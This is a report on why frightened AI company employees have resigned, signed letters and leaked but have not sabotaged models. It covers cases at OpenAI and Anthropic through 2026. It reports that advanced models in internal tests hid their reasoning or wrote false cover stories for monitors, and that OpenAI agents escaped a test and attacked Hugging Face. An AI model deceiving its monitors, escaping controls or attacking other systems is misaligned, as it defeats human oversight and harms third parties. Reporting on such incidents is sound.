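# Why AI company staff who fear their employers' technology have not sabotaged it, and what that shows

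## The question, and the ways an insider can act

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their staff say this technology could kill everyone. The researcher Jacob Coxon warned of this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want development to stop at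 once, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the same reporting, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

Yet no public case shows one of these people damaging a model, a training run or a backup to slow the work down. Outsiders have noticed the mismatch, though they usually put it more crudely. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke describes readers of Coxon's statement who thought nobody could really believe it, since anyone who did would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Goedecke thinks the staff are sincere. The doubt is harder to dismiss when it concerns sabotage by employees, because sabotage is less extreme than bombing and some employees already work with the systems.

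The missing act is sabotage by an insider who wants to reduce a danger he or she sees in the technology, and who does not act for money, revenge, politics or a foreign state. Insiders at AI companies have been accused of other things. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, mentions an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device and a former Google employee convicted of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. Neither man is accused of sabotaging a model because he feared it.

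### What there is to damage, and who can reach it

A "frontier" model can be defined by comparison with other models or by a fixed amount of computing power. RAND (2024), a study of AI security by the American research organisation of that name, applies the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the safety of such models, sets a threshold of computing power instead. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including later rounds of training. A model can therefore still count as frontier under the law years after better ones have overtaken it. The difference matters little for the question of sabotage, because the companies whose staff voice the fear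 are at the frontier by either definition.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they hold its abilities. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a thief would avoid the cost of training and pay only to run it. In RAND's estimates, which are for systems now long out of date, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

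The training run is the long computation that produces the weights. The company's machines process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time. A backup is a spare copy of weights, code or data that lets work resume after a loss. Companies keep backups mostly to guard against faults and honest mistakes, but backups also limit the damage a saboteur could do. Someone who destroyed one copy of a model might delay the company's work by days without depriving it of the model.

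Security specialists distinguish three kinds of failure for an asset such as a model's weights: the wrong people may see it (confidentiality), somebody may alter it (integrity), or it may be gone when its owner needs it (availability). A leak is a failure of confidentiality, while sabotage is a failure of integrity or availability. RAND's study, one of the most detailed public studies of security at AI companies, covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves them outside the study's scope, so the study contains much about leaks but little about sabotage.

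An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems or information, including contractors and interns as well as permanent staff. The amount of access varies widely. Know-how is the hardest thing to restrict because it sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, according to a companion RAND study on protecting it. Model weights are easier to restrict because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anybody there who could open its main store of code could also see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the store does not contain the model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls.

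Experts disagree sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some of the thirty or so RAND interviewed thought a company could not secure the weights without cutting that number drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Access can also extend beyond a company's own staff. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, VentureBeat reported.

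A saboteur also needs permission to change or delete files, whereas a leaker only needs permission to read them. Fewer people probably have permission to make changes. If so, the employees who could commit sabotage are a subset, perhaps a small one, of those who could leak, and the number of staff who voice fear is a poor guide to how many could act on it through sabotage.

### From objection to sabotage

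An employee who thinks the work is dangerous has many options that don't involve damaging anything. The table lists them roughly in order of severity, with an invented example of each.

| Action | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Internal objection | A researcher writes to her manager that the safety tests on a new model were too short. |
| Public criticism | An engineer signs an open letter for slower development, under his own name and with no confidential detail. |
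| Resignation | A team leader quits and publishes her reasons. |
| Report to a regulator | An employee tells a state official that the company has hidden a dangerous incident. |
| Leak to the press | A staff member gives a reporter an internal memo about an unreleased model. |
| Release of weights | Someone with access makes a private model available to strangers. |
| Sabotage | An employee deliberately ruins a training run so that the model arrives late or never. |

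Staff have done most of the things in the upper rows. Reuters reported that OpenAI employees complained about security to the company's leaders and board before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Staff have also called for restraint in open letters. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes one from July 2026 that asked for control over the pace of AI development. Public resignations are now "not uncommon" in the industry, according to Fortune (2026).

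Parts of the ranking are debatable. A report to a regulator is below resignation in the table because it brings the state in against the employer, but reporting may carry less legal risk for the employee than a critical post. SB 53 contains protections for whistleblowers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, while a former employee who criticises the company in public may break a contract. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. It does not fit a single row, because that person may be a manager, an official or a journalist. A leak is the passing on of confidential information without permission, whatever the motive, so a memo handed to a newspaper can be both a leak and whistleblowing. Mills' sources talked about unreleased models, but an outsider who has not seen their contracts cannot tell which of them, if any, leaked.

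Releasing a model's weights differs from an insider's other options because it spreads the technology that the employee fears. Sabotage is also drastic and also hurts the employer, but it takes a capability away, at least for a while. Release gives the capability to people whom nobody monitors, and nobody can recall the copies. The lack of frightened employees who publish weights therefore needs hardly any explanation, and counting it alongside the lack of sabotage would make the puzzle look bigger than it is.

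Sabotage means deliberately damaging or altering an employer's models, data, code or backups. Refusing an assignment is not sabotage, nor is arguing until a launch slips by a month, although either may delay the work more than a spoiled file would. The definition also excludes accidents, and it excludes theft because theft leaves the original in place.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for this choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state to which they are attached gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). According to Psych Safety's summary, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, economists had studied exit and neglected voice, while political scientists had studied voice without seeing exit as its alternative. Loyalty, the third term, is mainly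 an influence on the choice, since attached members put off leaving and give voice more time to work. Later researchers often treat loyalty as a separate response, in which people stay and wait for things to improve.

For an employee, exit means resigning, with or without a public explanation. Voice is best limited to open objection that stays within the rules, whether inside the company or in public. Coxon did both at once. A leak is harder to classify because it breaks the rules but still communicates something to somebody.

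Sabotage lies outside all three options. Staff who use exit or voice, by leaving or complaining, signal a problem to the organisation's leaders, who then decide what to do about it. A saboteur leaves them no decision to make, and if the act is secret, they may not even learn that anyone objected. Covert sabotage is best kept separate from voice, although Hirschman defined voice broadly enough that it could be read to include a wrecked training run. In Psych Safety's summary, voice covers any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs, from faint grumbling to violent protest. But even violent protest has an audience, and counting damage that has none as voice would erase the distinction the puzzle depends on.

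Workplace research describes a response closer to sabotage called "neglect", in which a dissatisfied worker stays but lets the work slide. *All powerful voice*, a paper on power in these choices, argues that studies of voice at work should routinely include neglect, along with exit and loyalty. Interviews for another study, *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, found dissenting employees actively thwarting policies they disagreed with, which the study calls sabotage. That is a looser use of the word than damage to models or data, and the cases came from ordinary policy disputes, but they show that some dissenters obstruct as well as complain. If anyone at an AI company were deliberately working slowly out of fear of the product, it would look much like ordinary slow work from outside and would not make the news.

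In Hirschman's scheme, voice takes effort, and people's readiness to use it depends on how much influence they expect to have. Several employees told Mills' outlet that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware, and some OpenAI staff left talks with management convinced that it cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. Under the scheme, we would then expect less voice and more exit. The scheme gives no reason to expect sabotage, so readers who assume that employees who despair of being heard must turn to it are relying on some other theory of behavior.

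### Two questions that people run together

One question is why, as far as anyone can tell, no insider has done this. There are at least five possible answers.

- Disbelief: few of the staff really think the danger is serious, and those who do tend to leave.
- Principled refusal: they believe it and still reject sabotage, because they think it wrong or expect it to fail or backfire.
- Deterrence: they fear prosecution, dismissal, the loss of vested equity (shares they have already earned) or a lawsuit under a non-disparagement clause (a contract term against criticising the company).
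- Chance: sabotage is rare in any workforce, and the group with both the motive and the access is so small that zero cases is roughly what one should expect.
- Concealment: somebody has done it or tried to, and the company either missed it or kept quiet.

These can all be partly true, even of the same person. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical engineer who thinks everyone will probably die but that his own actions barely change the odds. He also enjoys the money and the company of important people. His fear is sincere, but he has a reason to think sabotage futile, and his comfortable life gives him a reason not to dwell on it. Goedecke describes a more hopeful colleague, who believes that superintelligent AI is coming no matter who builds it, and that it could save humanity or end it. That person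 may feel obliged to build it first and build it safely, and would see damaging their own employer as helping a less careful rival.

The other question is what an observer should conclude from the lack of a case. The popular inference is that the staff don't really believe their technology is dangerous, but this follows only if sincere believers would very probably have produced a public case by now. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out 50% confident that the staff are sincere and assumes that insincere staff would never commit sabotage. If the observer thinks there is a 90% probability that sincere staff would have produced a known case, the lack of one should lower that confidence to about 9%. If the probability is 10%, confidence should fall only to about 47%.

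The conclusion depends on the middle figure, and the five explanations largely amount to different estimates of it. Refusal, deterrence, chance and concealment each lower it by making a public case unlikely even among people who mean what they say. The same reasoning applies to the companies' security. A clean record is good evidence that the controls work if several employees have tried to do damage and been stopped by them, but it is very weak evidence if nobody has tried.

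## Resignations, protests and open letters over safety

AI company staff who fear their employers' technology have not sabotaged it, but they have spoken up. Since 2020, employees of frontier developers have argued with their managers, signed letters, resigned and published their reasons, most often at OpenAI. The cases vary a good deal in what the person gave up, and even more in whether anything changed afterwards.

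### OpenAI from 2020 to 2023

Dario Amodei, a vice-president for research at OpenAI, left around the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. All of its founders had worked at OpenAI at some point, as the newsletter writer Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox*. Their premise, according to Zarkesh (2026) in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, was that the world would be better off if the people building advanced AI understood its risks deeply and would make real sacrifices to avoid them.

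Anthropic's founders gave up senior jobs at OpenAI but kept building the technology at a competing company. According to Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left in 2026, the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. This is one former employee's reading, though a fairly sympathetic one, since Zarkesh thinks the founders were sincere. If it is right, their resignations sped up the AI race.

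The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 is harder to classify. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and gave no safety reason. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter calling for his return and threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days.

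The OpenAI staff letter demanding Altman's return was not a rejection of caution. Miles Brundage, who later resigned saying that no company was ready for the technology, was among the first to sign, and at least one other signer told Obsolete they had changed their mind after more information came out. But the letter did weaken oversight. Altman's allies have since filled the board, and an independent investigation of the allegations against him ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article. Hirschman argued that people's objections carry more weight when they can leave, and here almost the entire workforce threatened to do so. No protest over safety has involved close to that share of a company's staff.

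### The departures of 2024

In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team called Superalignment, which was meant to keep AI from disempowering or killing humanity. The New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent. In May 2024 both of its heads, the company's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned in the same week (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever published no such complaint, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, places his exit amid disputes over how much priority safety should get.

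After Leike and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI dissolved their team, so the immediate effect was that the company did less of the safety work they wanted. Both men stayed in the field, Leike by joining Anthropic and Sutskever by founding his own company.

Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier, and he risked losing his vested equity by refusing to sign the company's exit contract. He believed OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) and was not ready for the consequences. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on those risks, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, objecting internally had become harder just as worried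 staff thought it most necessary, and Hirschman's scheme predicts resignations in that situation.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter was mostly about the right to object, though Techyes describes it as a demand for better safety and transparency practices. The signers wanted companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, set up an anonymous channel for concerns, tolerate open criticism and promise not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information after other channels had failed. Even these signers, some of the most alarmed people in the industry, presented disclosure as a last resort. The following year California's legislature, not the companies, met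 part of the demand by passing SB 53, which includes protections for whistleblowers.

Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for it, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company and disbanded his team. By then, in Obsolete's judgement, OpenAI had lost the majority of its most safety-conscious employees. Its headcount had meanwhile grown from 770 to about 1,700. People who leave over safety are easy to replace with people who are less worried, and their departure has little effect on a company growing that fast.

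### From Sharma's letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew attention because the company had mostly escaped public rebukes of this kind. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. In his resignation letter, he wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he gave no example. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* calls the letter painfully short of specifics, and the longer extracts in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* support that description. Sharma said the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, including AI, and that he hoped to study poetry and become invisible for a while. He asked nothing of Anthropic, and no change there has been credited to him.

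Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same month over a different danger. In an essay for the New York Times, she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because it would give the company a motive to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. She resigned on principle, but her objection was not about a catastrophe, so her case is not evidence of how people behave when they expect one.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a few weeks after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research completely, and that the resulting systems could advance too fast for people to oversee. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such work, according to the Center for AI Safety. The letter had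 more than 1,000 signatures at publication. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* later reported more than 1,200, and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* reported more than 1,300 by September. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

The 1,300 people who signed the petition were not defying their employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. The signers asked Washington for tools to use in a future slowdown that everyone would join, and did not ask their own companies to stop anything that week. Some signers went further in their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown, Axios reported. Signing a petition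 that one's boss approves of carries little risk, though, so a signature is weak evidence of how frightened the signer is. The petition is better evidence that the concern reaches the top of these companies.

### Coxon's resignation and his appeal to colleagues

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms the date, and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints the thread that followed. In it, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic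 had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that present models posed no risk of extinction, but at worst might hack into something and damage infrastructure. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he worried that the pressure of the race would lead it to cut corners later.

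We know more about what Coxon gave up than in most of these cases. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He kept equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is evidence that he was sincere, but he gave up less than someone who leaves behind years of unvested shares.

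Coxon ended the thread by asking researchers still at the companies to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether they wanted to start a training run for a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. They could carry on working because it was "happening anyway", or they could "call for different conditions". These researchers had the access a saboteur would need, and Coxon used the moment of his greatest influence to ask them to speak up. He thought agreements between American companies had become more feasible, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary to prevent a global race.

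Both admirers and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the word because he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say to one another in private. Some supporters of faster development believe his exit was part of a coordinated plot to bring about regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and afterwards took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who then helped to spread his statements.

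The thread drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike's 2024 post had 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, by Lichtenberg's count. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument was any better this time. Public opinion had turned against data centres in the spring of 2026, and claims of this sort can keep spreading because each repetition makes them seem more plausible, whether or not they are true. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The episode gave worried employees reason to expect more from speaking out. A junior researcher with no public profile had got the Senate's attention with a few posts, and it is hard to see how damaging a training run could have done as much.

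### Robinson and those who followed

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, left the company at the start of October after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument that releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. According to 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), he thought the attack on Hugging Face resulted from the industry's fast, loose way of working and was not a freak event. He wanted slower planning and several layers of protection, and thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power and aviation.

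Robinson also explained why he left rather than push for changes in staffing and culture from inside. According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing systems that they had little time for anything larger. He concluded that the companies also needed pressure from outside. He hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, but insisted that the decision to speak was entirely his. OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its safeguards and could halt training or delay a launch when necessary. The company had recently dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and his departure.

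Zarkesh, who had led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, published a letter to former colleagues on 26 November, about three months after leaving. In it, Zarkesh credits the company with good intentions and real sacrifices, but argues that its distrust of OpenAI and China has become self-serving, because a more charitable view of its competitors would weaken its safety argument for staying ahead of them. Zarkesh admits to seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. The letter's proposal is lawful and open. Zarkesh asks colleagues to trust rivals enough to support a shared limit on the pace of development, even one that hurts Anthropic's position.

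Vie McCoy resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of December. According to Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, McCoy fears that people will end up living under the rule of machines, with no say in their own future, and does not think extinction is the most likely outcome. McCoy no longer thought that working at OpenAI helped prevent rule by machines. McCoy wants development of the most powerful models to slow down, thinks voluntary restraint by companies is not enough, and now runs a movement for humans and AI to develop side by side.

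### The order of events, and the cases nobody hears about

Kokotajlo fits the usual account, in which staff complain first and leave when nobody listens. So does Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI. Landymore recounts that he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm, then left quietly. But Coxon had no record of dissent. A former colleague remembered him as a normal researcher with typical concerns, and he once resisted a friend's attempts to move him out of pretraining. Coxon and Zarkesh both spoke publicly only after leaving. Leaving made it possible for them to speak, partly because they no longer had jobs to lose. Joe Benton, who had been on Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also spoke out after leaving. He left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the research organisation METR and later wrote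 on X that we may not survive the race to build machines smarter than any human.

The public record is also lopsided. Alberto thinks many people leave the industry for good for Coxon's reasons, and that the press ignores them because it prefers stories about people moving to rivals, but nobody can check how many there are. Arguments inside the companies are even harder to count, because the successful ones don't lead to resignations. A researcher who persuades her manager to delay a launch has done more than most of the people named here, and we would probably never learn of it.

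### Protests on other grounds

Google's staff have taken stronger action over military work than AI staff have over the risk of human extinction. In 2018 several thousand of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In April 2024 employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 employees within days, and about 50 in total by the organisers' count.

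A sit-in disrupts work and breaks workplace rules, but the protesters act openly and accept the consequences. No comparable occupation over catastrophic risk has taken place at a frontier developer. AI staff who fear the technology have therefore left several tactics milder than sabotage unused, which makes the absence of sabotage less surprising. An explanation based only on the special difficulty of sabotage would not account for the absence of sit-ins.

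### Which concessions came from staff pressure

Altman's reinstatement is the clearest case of staff pressure succeeding, because the staff made a specific demand and backed it with a threat. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is nearly as clear. OpenAI also gave way over its exit contracts in May 2024, after Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage that followed. In all three cases, the company could meet the demand by reversing one decision, without falling behind a competitor.

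The training pauses of summer 2026 are much harder to credit to the staff. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took these steps partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. But according to Axios, Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, and he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". An attack on another company by OpenAI's own agents is reason enough to stop and investigate. Staff alarm may have made the decision easier or the pause longer, but nothing on record shows that it did.

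The companies' endorsement of a coordinated slowdown does not look like a concession either. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI helped word the letter. It is less clear whether the executives' statements in September were a concession. Within days of Coxon's thread, the leaders of rival developers agreed that it was time to slow down, and Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the chief executives' statements as adding to the public attention that the thread had drawn. But two days before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.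 Coxon probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, but he is less likely to have changed their views.

Anthropic has since accepted external evaluators inside the company, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh praises these steps as meaningful unilateral sacrifices but does not say what prompted them. Staff pressure plausibly explains part of this, since many senior people at Anthropic had publicly said they were afraid, but a company also has its own reasons to take such steps while governments are considering rules. Other steps have gone the opposite way. Anthropic earlier withdrew its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions, and the New York legislator Alex Bores says OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory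 outside audits.

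## What staff have leaked, and what they have not

Since 2023, AI company staff have repeatedly told outsiders things their employers had not made public, and a good deal of what the public knows about safety inside OpenAI comes from them. The puzzle of why frightened employees have not sabotaged the technology therefore does not extend to leaking, which takes less access than wrecking a training run and probably less nerve. Most people who resign over safety speak under their own names once they have left, but those who stay and talk to reporters do it anonymously, so they are easy to forget in arguments about sabotage. Staff mostly pass on opinions, complaints, policies and correspondence, and hardly ever anything that would help somebody build or run a model.

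### Anonymous accounts

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 is unusually well sourced, because Mills spoke to two dozen or more people for it. They said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. They also said that in internal tests, the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, and that staff were arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

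In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies do not dispute this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and noted that it had delayed a pretraining run.

The two dozen people who described the debates were not all leakers, however. Some worked outside the two companies, and an employee can say that colleagues are worried without giving away a secret. The report is still strong evidence that many insiders will talk to the press about danger.

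Accounts of this kind can also be wrong, and they are hard for readers to check. In November 2023 Reuters cited anonymous sources who said that OpenAI researchers had warned the board in a letter about an AI breakthrough, shortly before the board dismissed Altman. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted an anonymous source who said the board had never received one. Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later cited the Reuters story in a letter to Altman.

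A company's reply sometimes partly confirms a report. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had hurried the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns about the timing. OpenAI answered that it had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been "stressful for our teams", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The reply supports the claim about pressure but does not settle how good the tests were.

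### Documents shown to reporters

Leaked documents are harder to dismiss. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox published details of OpenAI's exit agreements, which put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. Her source was probably one or more former employees, since they were the people given the agreements. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal content standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that permitted "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

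The Vox papers concerned employees' freedom to speak, and the Meta standards concerned immediate harm a chatbot could do to a child. Neither leak was about a catastrophe, but they show that staff will hand over documents when they think a company is behaving badly, which is a broader motive than fear of the technology.

In late September 2026, the New York Times described emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no further security measures. According to DT Next, which carried the story, OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels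 for reporting them. The exchange reached the press only after the failure the employees had worried about, or something very like it, had happened.

An internal message can reach a newspaper without an employee leaking it. The same Times story says researchers at a security company, Hacktron, found a flaw that could have let them read OpenAI's messages on Slack, its workplace chat system. There is little doubt that workers leaked the emails, because the workers also spoke to the paper. There would be more doubt about a document that simply turned up online.

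Congress learned of the two employees' warnings through the emails rather than from OpenAI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had written to the company about its security incidents during the summer. According to a later letter from Casar and colleagues, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings. The lawmakers cited the Times for them instead. The summary accompanying *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) is nearly right that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents, but it leaves out people like these two employees.

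### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leaks to outside researchers are harder to identify than leaks to the press, because safety researchers at these companies talk to outside researchers as part of their jobs. They ask for comments on drafts and compare methods with people at universities and nonprofits. In both of the best-known disputes, the company decided afterwards whether the conversations had gone too far.

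OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher on its Superalignment team, in the spring of 2024. The main official reason was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming memo with outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he also says such sharing was normal at the company. Aschenbrenner thinks the real reason was a different memo, about OpenAI's poor protection against theft by foreign spies, which he had given to board members. By his account in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that the security memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him.

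OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure.

The two sides agree that he sent a document to people outside the company. They disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for sending it. The second question matters more for judging a claim of retaliation, but outsiders can't answer it. If everybody shares drafts despite written rules against it, a company could fire someone because the breach was flagrant or because it considered the person a nuisance, and the dismissal would look much the same to outsiders.

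### The October 2026 dismissals

The next dispute began with what looks like a real leak. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but within weeks the company had announced internally that it was investigating a leak. The report described the model's internal design, so it was closer to a trade secret than anything in the emails or policies above. Nobody has publicly established who the source was, or whether that person feared the model.

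The investigation led to Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of OpenAI's safety staff. Security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Journal had broken the news of the dismissals on 1 October.

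All three had been pressing the company on safety. Korbak and Balesni had co-led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the reasoning that models write out as they work, because people can use it to monitor the models. During the summer of 2026, Balesni had circulated a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier" and, according to the letter the three wrote, had coined the term "pacing". Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had let in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

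OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October its research leaders published a note saying the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company also said that they had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (quoted in KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

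The three deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders and say the stated reasons are a pretext. Each gives a different account of what those reasons were.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he says, and he calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley.
- Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He did send Greenblatt a version of his proposal, but says he had removed the company's secrets and had permission to discuss it.
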